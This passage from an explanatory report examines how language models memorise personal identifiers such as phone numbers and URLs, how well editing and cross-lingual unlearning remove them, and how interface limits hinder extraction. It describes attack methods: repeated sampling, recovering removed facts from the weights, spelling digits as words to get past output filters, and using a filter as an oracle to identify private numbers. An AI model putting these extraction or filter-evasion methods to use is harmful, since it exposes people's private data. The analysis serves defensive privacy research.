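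The edit didn't expose any new correct identifiers, unlike retraining in Borkar and colleagues' experiment. However, Ruzzetti and colleagues made only one attempt per prompt, and they edited only identifiers that had leaked in their own test. They would therefore have missed an identifier that takes 50 attempts to extract. Other researchers have recovered nearly twice as many email addresses from GPT-J by sampling repeatedly.

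*REVS* (2024) presents another editing method and uses a similar list. It reports 203 URLs of at least 40 characters that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reproduced exactly, so models can memorise long links as well as short home page addresses.

### Removal in one language

If a developer removes an identifier from a model and checks only with English prompts, the model may still reveal it in other languages. *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) reports that existing removal methods don't carry over from one language to another. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) says that in earlier work, removal in English had limited and inconsistent effects in other languages.

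More detailed tests found that removing facts in one language partly removes them in others, to a degree that depends on the languages. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on facts about 200 invented authors in one of five languages. They then trained the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about two of the authors, sometimes in a different language. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which had learned the facts in Turkish, at first scored 99 out of 100 on Turkish questions about those two authors. Removal in Turkish lowered the score to 4, while removal in English lowered it to 44 and removal in Chinese to 82.

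When the model had learned the facts in English, removing them in English also lowered its scores in the other four languages, from 10–15 to 4–10. Those scores were already low, so there was little to remove.

The facts were still partly in the model. Xiang and colleagues found that removal mostly changed the later layers, where a model turns its internal representation into words of a particular language. They computed the typical change by removing other authors, then subtracted it as the model answered. This recovered about half of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in a Gemma model. An attacker would need the weights to do this, and the team tuned the strength of the adjustment on the test questions, so these figures are close to a worst case.

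This fits with Nazare and colleagues' finding that a prompt and its translation look most alike in the middle layers. They suggest that removal methods may break the link to English wording without changing what the languages share. But they didn't test any removal method. Xiang and colleagues tested facts about authors, which a model can express in many ways, while a phone number has to be exact. Ruzzetti and colleagues' method edits every layer, so it might do better. Repeating their test on GPT-J with translated prompts would reveal little, because that model rarely gives phone numbers for translated prompts even without the edit. A multilingual model such as Llama-3.2-3B would be a better choice.

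### Limits on the interface

A company can also restrict what users can do with a model without changing the model. None of these experiments tested such restrictions directly, but they show which steps of the attack each restriction would hinder.

Hiding token probabilities hinders the ranking step. Without them, the attacker would have to keep every candidate or look for numbers that repeat. But the model would generate just as many real identifiers. Lukas and colleagues extracted 23% of the details in the court cases using only generated text, so hiding probabilities wouldn't have prevented that. Hiding them would hinder their reconstruction attack more, because it uses perplexity to choose among 64 names to fill a gap.

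Rate limits hinder the generation step. Lukas and colleagues' 15,000 queries would cost between $1.60 and $240 at the prices they quote. That cost alone wouldn't stop the attack, but a limit of 100 queries a day would stretch it to five months for anyone with a single account. Rate limits would most hinder attacks that need thousands of queries for each person. An attacker who has the exact text before an identifier may need only one query, which a rate limit wouldn't prevent.

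Limiting the number of queries shortens the attacker's list but also makes it more reliable, because the list becomes less reliable as it grows.

Output filters hide identifiers after the model generates them but before the user sees them. A filter that blocks anything formatted like a phone number would also block a shop's public number, and an attacker might get around it by asking for the digits as words. A company could instead block only numbers on a list of private ones. This would leave public numbers visible, but a company with such a list could have removed those private numbers before training.

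A list can also help the attacker. Suppose the shop's chatbot will repeat any phone number a user types unless the filter blocks it. An attacker with 300 candidates for Marta's number can ask the chatbot to repeat each one. If it repeats 202-555-0148 but not 202-555-0147, the attacker learns that 202-555-0147 is on the private list.
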